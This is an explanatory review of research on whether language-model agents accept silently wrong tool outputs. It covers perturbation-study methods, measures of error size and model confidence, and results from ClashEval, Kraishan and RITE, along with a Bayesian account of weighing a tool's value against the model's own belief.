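# How the Size of an Error and a Model's Own Confidence Predict Whether It Accepts a Wrong Tool Value

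## Silently wrong tool values and how acceptance is measured

A language model on its own only produces text. To look up a price, run a calculation or search the web, it needs a tool, which is software that a surrounding program runs on request. An agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and acting on the results, so its answers depend on the values the tools return. Some of those values are wrong but look normal. Researchers therefore plant false values in tool output and record when models accept them. One interpretation of the results is that models compare a returned value with their own estimate, so they accept a wrong value when the error is small or their confidence is low. A competing interpretation is that agents accept any value in the expected format and react only to error messages.

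Choosing between these readings requires some care in measurement, because the same runs can yield quite different percentages, and the same error can be large or tiny, depending on the measure used.

### Tool calls and silent faults

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, divides a tool call into five steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of available tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its inputs, for instance a weather tool and "Paris". The application runs the code. It then sends the output back in a second request, and the model writes its answer or makes further calls. This output, which may be a number, a record or a search result, is the tool return. It is normally all the model receives from the service behind the tool.

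A tool that fails usually reports the failure in its return. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a successful weather call returns "15 degrees", while a failed one returns a connection error and a field, `is_error`, set to true. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, also uses an error flag. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a request for a note that does not exist returns the flag and a list of the notes that do exist, so the model can correct its call. But the code around the tool sets the flag only if it detects that something has gone wrong.

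A silent fault is a tool failure that returns a well-formed but wrong value with no error message. For example, the European Central Bank usually updates its exchange rates at around 16:00 Central European Time on working days, according to its *Euro foreign exchange reference rates*. Suppose a currency service copies them once a day, at noon. At 17:00 an agent asks for today's dollar rate and gets yesterday's 1.160, although the bank has since published 1.172 (both figures are invented). The return has the right fields, the right number of decimals and a success code. The agent converts 50,000 euros into 58,000 dollars, which is 600 too few. If the service had been down, the agent would have received an error message and could have tried another source.

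*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent failure of an API (the interface through which programs query a service) as a response that has a success status but does not answer the request. In the paper's example, an agent asks a catalogue how many samples match two conditions but misnames one of the filters. The catalogue ignores that filter and returns the count of all samples that match the other condition. Such a response is internally consistent, so the fault can be found only by making further queries.

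Some definitions are wider. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) includes returns that are merely incomplete or ambiguous, as long as the call appears successful and nothing discloses the limitation. A list that stops at item 50 of 80 would qualify even if all 50 items were right. Studies of acceptance mostly use values that are definitely wrong, because grading requires a known right answer.

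### How a perturbation study works

A perturbation study replaces a correct value with a wrong one of known kind and size and records the model's answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with several tools, including a code executor, which runs programs the model writes. An illustrative problem is 12.5 × 9.84, whose answer is 123.

The study begins with the model's prior answer, which is the answer it gives without a tool return or document. Yang and colleagues give the model each problem three times without the tool and count the problem as solvable by the model if at least two answers are correct.

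Next, the model gets the tool and writes code, which the executor actually runs. Because the code correctly returns 123, the planted error is the only thing wrong. If the code crashes, the ordinary error message is passed on unchanged.

Yang and colleagues then replace the correct values by multiplying or dividing every number in the output by a factor *r* = 1 + *p*/100, and in half of the problems they also reverse the sign. In their milder condition *p* lies between 1 and 100, and in the harsher one between 101 and 10,000. With *p* = 50, the model would see 184.5 or 82 in place of 123, or the negative of either. A second language model rewrites search results, because a false name has to fit the sentences around it and no trace of the true one may remain.

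Yang and colleagues keep the factor fixed for each problem, so a model that reruns its code gets the same wrong number. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, corrupts a single return and lets later calls behave normally, so a repeated call can reveal the fault. A model that double-checks would therefore do better against the single corruption, which resembles a passing glitch, than against the fixed factor, which resembles a bug in a service.

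The researchers then have to confirm that the wrong value reached the model, because agents choose their own queries and may never call the tool. Kraishan dropped 226 of 1,920 trials because the planned fault never occurred. Including such runs makes a model look more resistant than it is, since it had no wrong value to accept.

The final answer comes last and can match the model's own prior answer, the tool's value, or neither. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) sorts answers this way for documents placed in the prompt. "Neither" includes third values, refusals and arithmetic slips. Some answers present both values without choosing, and Yang and colleagues label those separately and do not count them as acceptance. They also grade against the correct answer rather than the prior one, so when a model repeats its own mistake on an arithmetic problem, its answer counts as "neither".

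### How far off is a wrong value?

Deviation is the distance of the wrong value from a reference point. For numbers, it can be measured in several ways that give different results. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), a study of a broken calculator, illustrates this with 123 changed to 119 and to −123. Below, *t* is the true value and *w* is the wrong one.

| Measure | 123 → 119 | 123 → −123 | Which error is larger? |
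|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference, \|*w* − *t*\| | 4 | 246 | −123 |
| Ratio, *w*/*t* (1 means no error) | 0.967 | −1 | −123 |
| Size of the logarithm of the ratio, \|ln(*w*/*t*)\| | 0.033 | undefined; 0 if one drops the sign | 119, if one drops the sign |
| Changed characters | 2 | 1 | 119 |
| Category | wrong digits | wrong sign | no built-in order |

The count of changed characters is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. Changing 123 to −123 takes one inserted minus sign, while changing it to 119 takes two substituted digits. The sign error is therefore smaller by this count, even though its numerical difference is about sixty times larger.

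An absolute difference of 4 is small for 123 but large for 5, so a ratio can be a better measure of error. Taking the logarithm of the ratio treats doubling and halving as equally large errors (0.69 each), but it is undefined when the sign changes, so Yang and colleagues vary sign separately from size. Ratios are misleading for dates, since 1876 in place of 1976 is off by a century but gives a ratio of 0.95.

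Arithmetic can't measure how far a wrong name or claim is from the truth, so researchers sort these errors into categories, such as a similar real name or an absurd one. When the question is who the German chancellor is, Yang and colleagues plant a former chancellor (Olaf Scholz), an invented person (Teslan Fengrave), or the answer to an unrelated question ("11"). Most readers would call the former chancellor the subtlest error, but whether "11" is further from the truth than an invented politician is subjective.

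The choice of measure matters most for a dose-response curve, which plots adoption rate against the size of the deviation. The same runs may produce a curve that falls steeply when plotted against the number of changed characters but looks flat when plotted against absolute difference.

The size of an error also depends on whether it is measured from the true value or from the answer the model would have given without the tool. The two measurements agree only when the model's own answer is correct. Suppose the true value is 30, the model's own answer is 20, and the tool returns 45. The returned value is 1.5 times the true value but 2.25 times the model's answer. Experimenters usually control the first ratio, but if models weigh a tool value against their own beliefs, acceptance should depend on the second.

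### Three measures of confidence

Confidence here means how sure the model is of its prior answer. Researchers can estimate it from token probability, agreement across repeated answers, or the model's own statement.

Wu and colleagues use token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. This measure doesn't distinguish doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. A model split between "1200" and "1,200" gets a low score even though both are the same answer. Token probability can also mislead for models that reason at length before answering. Once the reasoning has produced a number, the probability of copying it into the answer is close to 1, even if the steps before it were unreliable.

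Agreement is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times. This measure avoids the wording problem if equivalent answers are counted as the same, but a model that repeats one misconception every time appears fully confident. With only three repetitions, the scale is also very coarse.

Stated confidence is what a model writes when asked how sure it is. It takes little effort to collect and works with any model, but a model may habitually write "95%" regardless of how often it is right. Dip and colleagues record the confidence agents state when they answer after using a tool, so the figure reflects the value the tool returned as well as the agent's prior belief.

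### Adoption, override and the choice of denominator

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which the wrong value reached the model and appeared in its final answer:

adoption rate = (runs whose final answer is the wrong value) / (runs in which the wrong value reached the model)

The override rate is the same fraction, computed only over items that the model answers correctly without the tool. The restriction matters because relying on a tool is reasonable when the model can't answer correctly without it, but giving up a correct answer is harder to justify.

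Here is an invented study of 100 runs, one per question.

| | Tool's value | Own answer | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong value delivered, prior answer correct | 20 | 25 | 5 | 50 |
| Wrong value delivered, prior answer wrong | 24 | 2 | 4 | 30 |
| Wrong value never delivered | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 44 | 47 | 9 | 100 |

The same results can make a model look careful or gullible, depending on which runs are counted. The model adopted the tool's value in 44 of all 100 runs, or 44%. Among the 80 runs in which the value arrived, the adoption rate is 44/80, or 55%. The override rate, which covers only questions the model got right by itself, is 20/50, or 40%. On questions the model got wrong by itself, it adopted the tool's value in 24 of 30 runs, or 80%.

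The numerator can also vary. Judging by its formula, the "context bias" that Wu and colleagues define counts every wrong final answer on questions where the prior answer was right. Including the five "neither" runs in this way raises the rate from 40% to 50%.

Adoption rates can also differ between models solely because one has more correct prior answers. Suppose a second model accepts wrong values at the same rates as the first, 40% where its prior answer is correct and 80% where it is not, but only 20 of its 80 prior answers are correct. Its adoption rate is (8 + 48)/80, or 70%, compared with 55% for the first model.

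The override rate avoids most of this problem, but it depends on how a study decides that the model knew the answer. Blind guessing on a four-choice question is right 25% of the time, and requiring two correct answers out of three lowers that to about 16%. Denominators can also differ within one study. For search, Yang and colleagues count only runs in which the planted value arrived. For the main code-executor tests, they count every scheduled run and treat missing answers and failed requests as non-adoption, so those percentages tend to be slightly low.

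### Noticing, and why it needs a baseline

A model counts as noticing if its output or reasoning shows any sign that it doubted the returned value, whether or not it then rejected the value. The noticing rate is the share of runs with such a sign. Yang and colleagues look for explicit statements in the reasoning that a returned value is wrong, suspicious or in conflict with another calculation, and separately for warnings to the user. Their label for conflict in the reasoning also includes complaints about formatting and rounding. Some providers release only summaries of a model's reasoning, or nothing for a given run, so this rate covers only runs with reasoning or a summary to read.

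A noticing rate from faulty runs alone means little, because models also express doubt in fault-free runs. They may hedge out of habit or react to real errors in the test environment, such as a refused login. Whoever labels the transcripts also makes mistakes. Kraishan therefore has another language model label both faulty and fault-free runs. It sees one tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and isn't told whether the run is faulty.

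Suppose 36 of the 80 faulty runs (45%) in the invented study contain some sign of doubt, as do 20 of 80 fault-free runs (25%). The planted error then accounts for only 20 of the 45 percentage points. If background doubt is equally common in both sets and independent of detection, the model detected (0.45 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 27%, of the faults.

Tests that ask a model to accept or reject a value need the same protection. Sun and colleagues mix 300 wrong calculator outputs with 300 correct ones, so a model that rejects everything scores only 50%, even though it catches every error. Measuring recovery from a fault needs its own baseline, because two fault-free runs of the same task can end differently by chance. Kraishan measures how often fault-free runs end the same way and compares the faulty runs with that rate instead of with 100%.

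## The case that models weigh a returned value against their own answer

The idea that a model checks a returned value against its own estimate rests largely on ClashEval, a 2024 study in which Wu and colleagues changed facts in documents by known amounts. Models adopted a wrong value less often when it was further off or when they were surer of their own answer. Both patterns make sense if a model compares the value with what it already believes. Newer models have replaced all six that the study tested, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The argument depends on the two patterns, which have some problems of their own.

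### How ClashEval altered its documents

The benchmark has 1,294 questions in six domains, although the domain counts add up to only 1,278. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions from web pages: drug information on UpToDate (a reference site for clinicians), Wikipedia's lists of Olympic records, Associated Press articles from March 2024, and random Wikipedia articles. Each question has a short answer that appears in an excerpt from the page. Wu and colleagues then put wrong answers into the excerpts.

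| Domain | Questions | How the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Drug dosages | 249 | multiplied by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10 |
| News | 238 | same multipliers |
| Olympic records | 191 | same multipliers |
| Years | 200 | moved by up to 100 years either way, in steps of 20 |
| Personal names | 200 | Bob Green becomes Rob Greene (slight), Bilgorn Grevalle (significant) or Blob Lawnface (comical) |
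| Cities | 200 | Miami becomes Fort Lauderdale (slight), Marisole (significant) or Miameme (comical) |

Each model first gave its own answer without an excerpt, then answered again with instructions to use a retrieved excerpt that contained either the correct value or an altered one. Because some excerpts were correct, a model could not do well by ignoring every document. The six models were GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama-3. Token probabilities were available only for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3, so the confidence results cover only those three.

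### Two questions, value by value

One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg.

| Dose in the document (mg) | Multiple of the reference answer | Multiple of GPT-4o's own answer | GPT-4o's final answer (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 20 |
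| 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 20 |
| 30 | 1 | 1.5 | 30 |
| 45 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 45 |
| 300 | 10 | 15 | 20 |

These results only partly fit the weighing view. As the view predicts, GPT-4o rejected the extreme doses, 3 and 300, and went back to its own answer of 20, while it accepted the correct dose, 30, and also 45. But it rejected 12, which is closer to 20 than 45 is, both by difference (8 against 25) and by ratio (a factor of 1.7 against 2.25). Distance from the reference answer fits the results better, since 45 is off by a factor of 1.5 and 12 by a factor of 2.5. A single run can't settle much, but this one suggests that a model's top answer is a poor guide to which other values it treats as plausible. GPT-4o may have treated 30 or 45 as a plausible maximum and 12 as too low, even though it answered 20.

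The second question asks for the Olympic record in the men's 10,000 metres speed skating. The reference answer is 49.45 seconds, and GPT-4o gave the same time without a document. It rejected 4.904 seconds (about a tenth of the reference) but accepted 19.618 seconds (0.4 times), 1:13.567 (1.5 times) and 8:10.450 (ten times). GPT-4o therefore accepted a tenfold error here after rejecting one in the drug question, although its own answer for the record matched the reference.

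However, the example as printed must be wrong, because nobody skates ten kilometres in 49 seconds, which would take a speed of over 700 km/h. The actual record is 12:30.74, set in Beijing in 2022. Caeleb Dressel won the 100 metres butterfly in Tokyo in 49.45 seconds, so the example probably pairs a swimming record with the wrong question. If GPT-4o was answering the swimming question, it accepted a time of eight minutes for two lengths of the pool, which is a striking failure. If it was answering the question as printed, accepting 8:10.450 was more understandable, because that time is much closer to the true record than the "correct" answer is. The altered times are also multiples of 49.045 instead of 49.45, apparently because of a slip in converting the hundredths. The example shows that GPT-4o accepted a value ten times its own, but not how absurd that value was.

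A model can reject an absurd name or city without keeping its own answer. GPT-4o's prior answer for Ivan Rybovalov's birthplace was Kharkiv, while the reference answer was Simferopol. The model accepted "Sevastopol" from an altered excerpt, but when the excerpt had "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered "Simferopol". Presumably the distorted name or the text around it was enough of a clue.

### What the six models did

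The override rate ranged from 31.3% for Claude Opus to 62.6% for GPT-3.5. The last column below shows the opposite case, where only the document was right.

| Model | Adopted the wrong value | Kept its own correct answer | Neither | Adopted a correct value when its own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
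| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

None of the models simply copied its document, although GPT-4o gave up a correct answer in 60.8% of cases. A model that only copied would have scored about the same in the first and last columns, but the scores differed by 59 percentage points for Claude Opus, 30 for GPT-4o and 22 for GPT-3.5. Some of this difference must come from the comical names and tenfold doses, which have no counterpart among the correct values. Even so, the models could tell good values from bad ones to some extent, and some did so much better than others.

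Models adopted wrong values less often as the deviation grew. Wu and colleagues fitted a straight line to this trend for each model and domain, and the lines for models that did better on the benchmark started lower and fell more steeply. At the same deviation, Claude Opus followed wrong values 30% less than GPT-4o.

Adoption also fell as the token probability of the prior answer rose. The researchers sorted questions into ten bins by this probability, from 0 to 1, and fitted a line through the bins' adoption rates. The slopes ran from −0.1 to −0.45, which means that adoption would drop by about 10 to 45 percentage points across the whole range. With a slope of −0.1, a model that was almost certain would take the document's value nearly as often as one that was guessing. Confidence made more difference for years than for news, where GPT-4o could answer only 8.8% of the questions without a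 document.

The result for deviation is stronger than the result for confidence. The researchers set the deviation themselves, so the altered value caused the fall in adoption, but they could only observe confidence. Questions a model is confident about probably concern better-known people and events, and they may differ in other ways that make a wrong value easier to spot.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. A strict prompt instructed GPT-4 to adhere to the context and added, "Do not rely on your previous knowledge". A loose prompt asked for reasonable judgment based on what the model knew of the subject. With the loose prompt, GPT-4 adopted the document's values less often, and its adoption fell more steeply as its confidence in its own answer rose. This supports the weighing view, because it means the model had a belief that it could use when allowed to. It also means that part of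 the adoption in the main results came from following instructions, since the standard prompt told models to use the context. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which eight models were told to answer only from a document that contained a false claim, and they followed it between 95% and 99% of the time.

Finally, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude Opus five documents instead of one, adding four that resembled the query. GPT-4o's override rate fell from 58.2% to 38.3% (the single-document figure differs slightly from the 60.8% above). It still adopted 86.8% of correct values when its own answer was wrong, down from 90.3%, so it had become more selective. Claude Opus did not become more selective. Its override rate fell by only 5 points, from 28.7% to 23.7%, while its adoption of correct values fell by 12, from 90.1% to 77.8%, so the extra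 documents seem mainly to have distracted it.

### Problems with the evidence

The most serious problem is that Wu and colleagues describe the deviation in two different ways. They describe it in their text as the distance between the model's prior answer and the value in the document, but in the caption to the plots as the distance from the reference information. The dataset supports the caption. In *ClashEval Supplemental Material*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) define the recorded degree of modification as the change from the original answer, and they do not mention any model's answer.

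GPT-4o's own answer was correct on only 46.7% of the questions and Llama-3's on 22.8%, so a value's distance from the reference usually differs from its distance from the model's own answer, as with the olanzapine doses. If the plots use the reference, they show that models reject values far from the truth, which only indirectly supports the claim that models compare values with their own answers. In that case, the real effect could also be stronger than it looks, because plotting against the wrong distance blurs the curve.

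According to the abstract, GPT-4o overrides its correct answers over 60% of the time, but the same paper lists a "context bias" of 30.4% for it. The second figure is half of the first (60.8%), and the same holds for the other five models, up to rounding. The lower figure appears to come from dividing by all the cases in which either the document or the prior answer was correct, with equal numbers of each. Under the paper's written formula, which also counts the "neither" answers, the figure should be 67.3%. Comparisons of models across studies should use the 60.8%.

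The plots' straight lines are a reasonable way to show that adoption falls, but they can't distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop at some threshold, which matters for knowing which errors get through. The numerical plots stop at two "log-fold" changes, without a stated base. That is a factor of 7.4 with natural logarithms or 4 with base 2, so the tenfold errors may lie outside the plotted range. The plots also use the absolute size of the change, so they put a tenth of the dose and ten times the dose at the same point.

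Wu and colleagues plot adoption against deviation and confidence separately, but not against both together. If models weigh a returned value against their own answer, a confident model should reject large deviations much more often than an unsure one, but small deviations only slightly more often. The published results don't show whether this was the case.

Lastly, the wrong values were in documents, not in the output of a tool. Two earlier studies suggest that the surrounding text matters. The first, *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021), swapped names in passages, so that one passage said the United States declared war on Taiwan, instead of Germany, in 1917. The models had been trained on similar questions, and they rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. When the swap put words where a number belonged, the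 main model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on questions close to its training data.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such swaps were too crude. For example, a passage altered to make London the capital of the USA might still mention the Washington Monument, which makes the change easy to detect. When they had ChatGPT write whole passages supporting the false answer instead, the models' stubbornness almost disappeared. Given two such passages and none supporting its own answer, GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of the cases where it chose between the two answers, and ChatGPT did so in 3.7%. Given one passage for each answer, they kept their own in 65.4% and 43.0% of such cases, respectively. The models also kept their own answers more often on questions about popular subjects, which fits the idea that models are harder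 to sway when their beliefs are firmer.

ClashEval mostly replaced single facts inside real excerpts, although GPT-4o rewrote the passages on drugs and news. Models may therefore have resisted some of the altered facts because they conflicted with the surrounding text. A bare number from a pricing service has no surrounding text, so ClashEval may overstate how well agents would resist wrong tool values.

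### The same idea as a calculation

The weighing view is easier to test when stated exactly. The example below uses invented numbers to show how an ideal reasoner would treat a value returned by a tool. No one has fitted this model to ClashEval.

Suppose a tool returns the value *v*. Either the tool worked and *v* is the true value, or it failed silently and *v* is a faulty value. Before anyone looks at *v*, the probability that the tool worked is its reliability, *r*. If *r* = 0.95, the odds that the tool worked are 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1.

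Next, consider how well each possibility explains the value. If the tool worked, *v* is as likely as the model's own belief makes it, since the tool simply returned the truth. Call this *p*(*v*). If the tool failed, the likelihood of *v* depends on what faulty values look like. Call this *q*(*v*). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the two parts:

odds that the tool is right = [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

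Suppose a model's estimate of a dose is about 30 mg. Doses vary by factors more than by fixed amounts, so a normal distribution (a bell curve) in log10 of the dose, centred on 30 mg, represents the model's belief. A confident model has a standard deviation of 0.1, which puts about two thirds of its belief between 24 and 38 mg. An unsure model has a standard deviation of 0.5, which widens that range to about 9 to 95 mg. Suppose also that faulty values are spread evenly over four decades (factors of ten), from 0.3 to 3,000 mg, so *q* is 0.25 per decade throughout that range.

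If the tool returns 60 mg, twice the expected dose, the log10 of the ratio is 0.301. For the sure model, that is three standard deviations from the expected dose, where *p* is 0.043 per decade. Dividing by 0.25 gives 0.172, and multiplying that by 19 gives odds of 3.27 to 1, or 77%. The same steps give the other values.

| Returned dose (mg) | Multiple of 30 | Probability that the tool is right, sure model | Probability that the tool is right, unsure model |
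|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| 45 | 1.5 | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| 60 | 2 | 77% | 98% |
| 90 | 3 | 0.3% | 97% |
| 300 | 10 | practically 0% | 89% |

The confident model goes from almost fully trusting the tool's value to almost fully distrusting it as the error grows from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 3. The unsure model would still favor the tool's value when it is off by a factor of ten.

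### What follows from the calculation

On this view, the effect of a deviation depends on its size relative to the model's own uncertainty. The sure model reaches even odds when the returned dose is 2.2 times what it expected, and the unsure model at 27 times. In standard deviations, these points are close, at 3.4 and 2.9. A plot of adoption against the raw factor mixes sure and unsure cases, so it may show a gentle slope even if every decision has a sharp threshold. This is one reason not to read much into ClashEval's straight lines.

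Deviation and confidence also interact. A model's confidence has almost no effect on whether it accepts a value 1.5 times the expected dose, but almost entirely determines whether it accepts one three times the expected dose. A study that averages over all deviations will find a moderate effect of confidence that is too large for small errors and too small for big ones. The slopes of −0.1 to −0.45 could be such averages, but only an analysis of deviation and confidence together would show whether they are.

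Accepting a small error can be the correct inference. When the sure model gets 45 mg, there is a 98.5% probability that the tool is right. If the model rejected all such returns, it would reject 985 correct values for every 15 wrong ones. A perturbation study delivers wrong values far more often than a real tool would (as Wu and colleagues acknowledge for their own data), so a model that reasons perfectly for normal conditions will seem to accept wrong values too readily in the study. An override rate by itself therefore doesn't show bad reasoning, and has to be compared with what the model could have inferred from the information available to it.

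The answer also depends on what faults look like. Spreading faulty values evenly over four powers of ten makes the model's task easy, because most of them would then be far off. Many real faults, such as returning yesterday's price, produce values close to the truth. Suppose that faulty values typically miss the true dose by only about 25%, with the same bell shape and a standard deviation of 0.1. At 45 mg, the sure model should then put the probability that the tool is right at about 93% instead of 98.5%. That is slightly more suspicion but far too little to reject the value, because comparing a value with one's own estimate is a weak test for small faults.

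Reliability matters less than one might expect, at least for a sure model. If *r* falls from 0.95 to 0.5, the model's point of even odds moves from 2.2 to 1.7 times the expected dose. If *r* rises to 0.999, the point moves to 2.8. At that same *r* of 0.999, however, the unsure model would accept every value in the four decades, so its behaviour would look exactly like blind deference.

The near-zero figures in the table depend on the further assumption that the sure model can't be completely mistaken. Suppose it allows a 5% chance that its memory is worthless, in which case the true dose could be anywhere in the four decades. Then its trust in the tool never falls below about 49%, even for a tenfold deviation, because the tool and the memory are each right 95% of the time. Quite a few accepted tenfold errors would therefore be consistent with the weighing view. The evidence would count against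 it only if adoption stayed just as high for large deviations as for small ones when the model is demonstrably sure of its answer.

Psychologists have used the same kind of calculation for human perception. Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, presented 19 people with a brief visual signal and a tone, at the same or different positions, and asked where each one was. The visual signal pulled the perceived position of the tone towards it, and the pull weakened as the two moved apart. A Bayesian model with two possibilities, one common source or two separate ones, accounted for 97% of the variation in the responses with four parameters. The change from combining signals to separating them is gradual and nonlinear, according to *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, a review of this research. The analogy is imperfect,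 since people can settle on a position in between, while a language model usually gives one value or the other. (In one ClashEval example, GPT-4o believed 1975, read 1987 and answered 1977, which might be a compromise or just a slip.)

### Do models follow the formula?

The evidence so far is only partial, and it comes from hints and advice instead of tool returns. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or a dog thought the answer was, say, C. They ran every question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how far it moved the probability of C.

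Under Bayes' rule, a hint from a source of fixed reliability multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by a constant, whatever the odds were before. Guo and colleagues found roughly this pattern on average when the answer's initial probability was between 10% and 90%. If a hint multiplies the odds by 7, for example, an answer with a probability of 50% rises to 88%, while one with 10% rises only to 44%. So the models combined the hint with what they already believed, roughly as the rule requires, rather than just copying it.

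Two of the models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, did not properly account for the source's reliability. With four choices, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance, so its hint should change nothing, and a source that is never right should make its suggestion less likely. Yet when Guo and colleagues told the models that the source had an accuracy of 25% or even zero, the probability of the suggested answer still rose substantially. The hint "the answer is not (X)" did lower the probability of X, so the models could use negative information in that form. They seem to have combined the hint with their beliefs properly while setting the source's reliability, *r*, far too high. The models had only two to three billion parameters, far fewer than those behind most agents, so the finding may not apply to larger models.

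Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models more directly with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them the advice of a second, fictitious model along with its supposed accuracy. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted their answer, compared with advice that agreed with it. They also changed their answers less often when the first answer was visible. Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, did so in 13.1% of cases when its first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Part of this difference is chance, since a model that can't see its first answer may just produce a different one. But an agent usually calls a tool without writing down an estimate first, so its situation is closer to the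 hidden-answer condition, in which models changed their answers more often.

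## The case that agents defer to the tool and react only to error messages

A rival to the weighing view holds that agents react to error messages and pay little attention to how plausible a returned value is. On this view, an agent that gets a timeout message will retry or look for another route, but it will accept a wrong price in the expected field, whether the price is off by 5% or by 500%. Kraishan concludes that agents "respond to the error channel rather than to the content" of a tool return. The reasoning is that an agent can understand an error message without knowing the subject, but to catch a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as the capacity of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list.

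If agents defer to the tool and react only to error messages, they should notice failures that come with an error message far more often than silent ones, and several studies have found that they do. The size of a silent error should also make little difference, but those studies were not designed to test that.

### Announced and silent failures in the same tasks

Kraishan tested six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and vehicles. Each of the 1,920 trials had at most one fault. Three of the four fault types produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a rejected argument, as if someone had renamed a parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but returned a wrong value. A number was off by 20 to 60 percent, a list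 was missing an item, or a field had different content.

| Condition | What the agent received | Agent treated the result as a problem | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | correct result | 26.8% | 306 |
| Timeout | error message | 91.6% | 379 |
| Missing tool | error message | 91.2% | 273 |
| Renamed parameter | error message | 91.2% | 284 |
| Wrong value | normal-looking result | 58.8% | 374 |

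Across the three announced faults, agents doubted the result 91.3% of the time. The rate for wrong values is less certain, with a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%. Correcting for background doubt, under the same assumptions as before, suggests that agents detected about 88% of announced faults and 44% of silent ones. The 44% figure counts against the strict form of the deference view, because agents that reacted only to error messages would have doubted wrong values no more often than correct ones, which they doubted 26.8% of the time. The results therefore support a weaker claim, that error messages alert agents to faults much more effectively than wrong content does.

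Kraishan's study never grades how wrong a value is, although its results section has the heading "Detection depends on visibility, not severity". Its evidence about severity is that agents detected the three announced faults at nearly identical rates, even though the faults required different responses (retrying, finding another tool, or rewording the call). None of these faults delivers a wrong value, so the similar rates don't show whether agents notice large errors more often than small ones.

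The silent faults don't resolve that question either, because the altered numbers are all off by 20 to 60 percent, and Kraishan reports one detection rate for altered numbers, shortened lists and replaced fields together. To measure how detection changes with the size of the error, a study would need to test several sizes, ideally from a few percent to a factor of ten or more.

The weighing view also predicts that agents will accept many errors in this band. In the earlier dose example, even the sure model assigned a 98.5% probability to the tool being right when the value was 1.5 times what it expected. Kraishan's agents usually had less prior information than that model, because they could not know the balance of a simulated trading account before looking it up. They could catch a wrong balance only if it conflicted with something else in the task.

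These rates also measure how often agents noticed a wrong value, which doesn't show how often they adopted it. Kraishan checked whether each run left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run. Runs with a wrong value matched 60.4% of the time, compared with 63.3% for pairs of fault-free runs, so the wrong values seem to have done little harm. But this measure would miss an agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user, because doing so changes nothing in the environment.

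Two smaller results fit the deference view better, because neither a general request to check nor extra reasoning made these agents better at noticing faults. Kraishan added an instruction to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was as expected. The two Claude models that received it noticed wrong values 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without it. Models that reason at length before acting noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their standard counterparts, although only the Qwen pair showed a difference that held up under different analyses.

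### Why another benchmark finds much less noticing

In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models on nine e-commerce workflows and found much lower rates. In their example, a user mostly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. After a software update, the profile tool lists the user's interest as "blockchain" instead of "local sports".

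The benchmark has 167 such cases, each in three versions. The agent receives a log of earlier steps that ends with a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an obvious failure. It can then continue the task in any way, and it can get the correct value by repeating the call that produced the logged result.

| | Correct value | Silent error | Announced failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent noticed the problem (range over ten models) | – | 20.8–33.6% | 46.8–59.4% |
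| Agent completed the task (range over ten models) | 71.6–82.7% | 27.7–40.3% | 50.7–56.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model at noticing silent errors, but it caught only a third of them. Kraishan's older and mostly weaker models appear to have caught well over half. Greater ability is unlikely to explain this. These models also score far higher on announced failures, which take little reasoning to notice, so much of the difference probably comes from how the two studies were set up.

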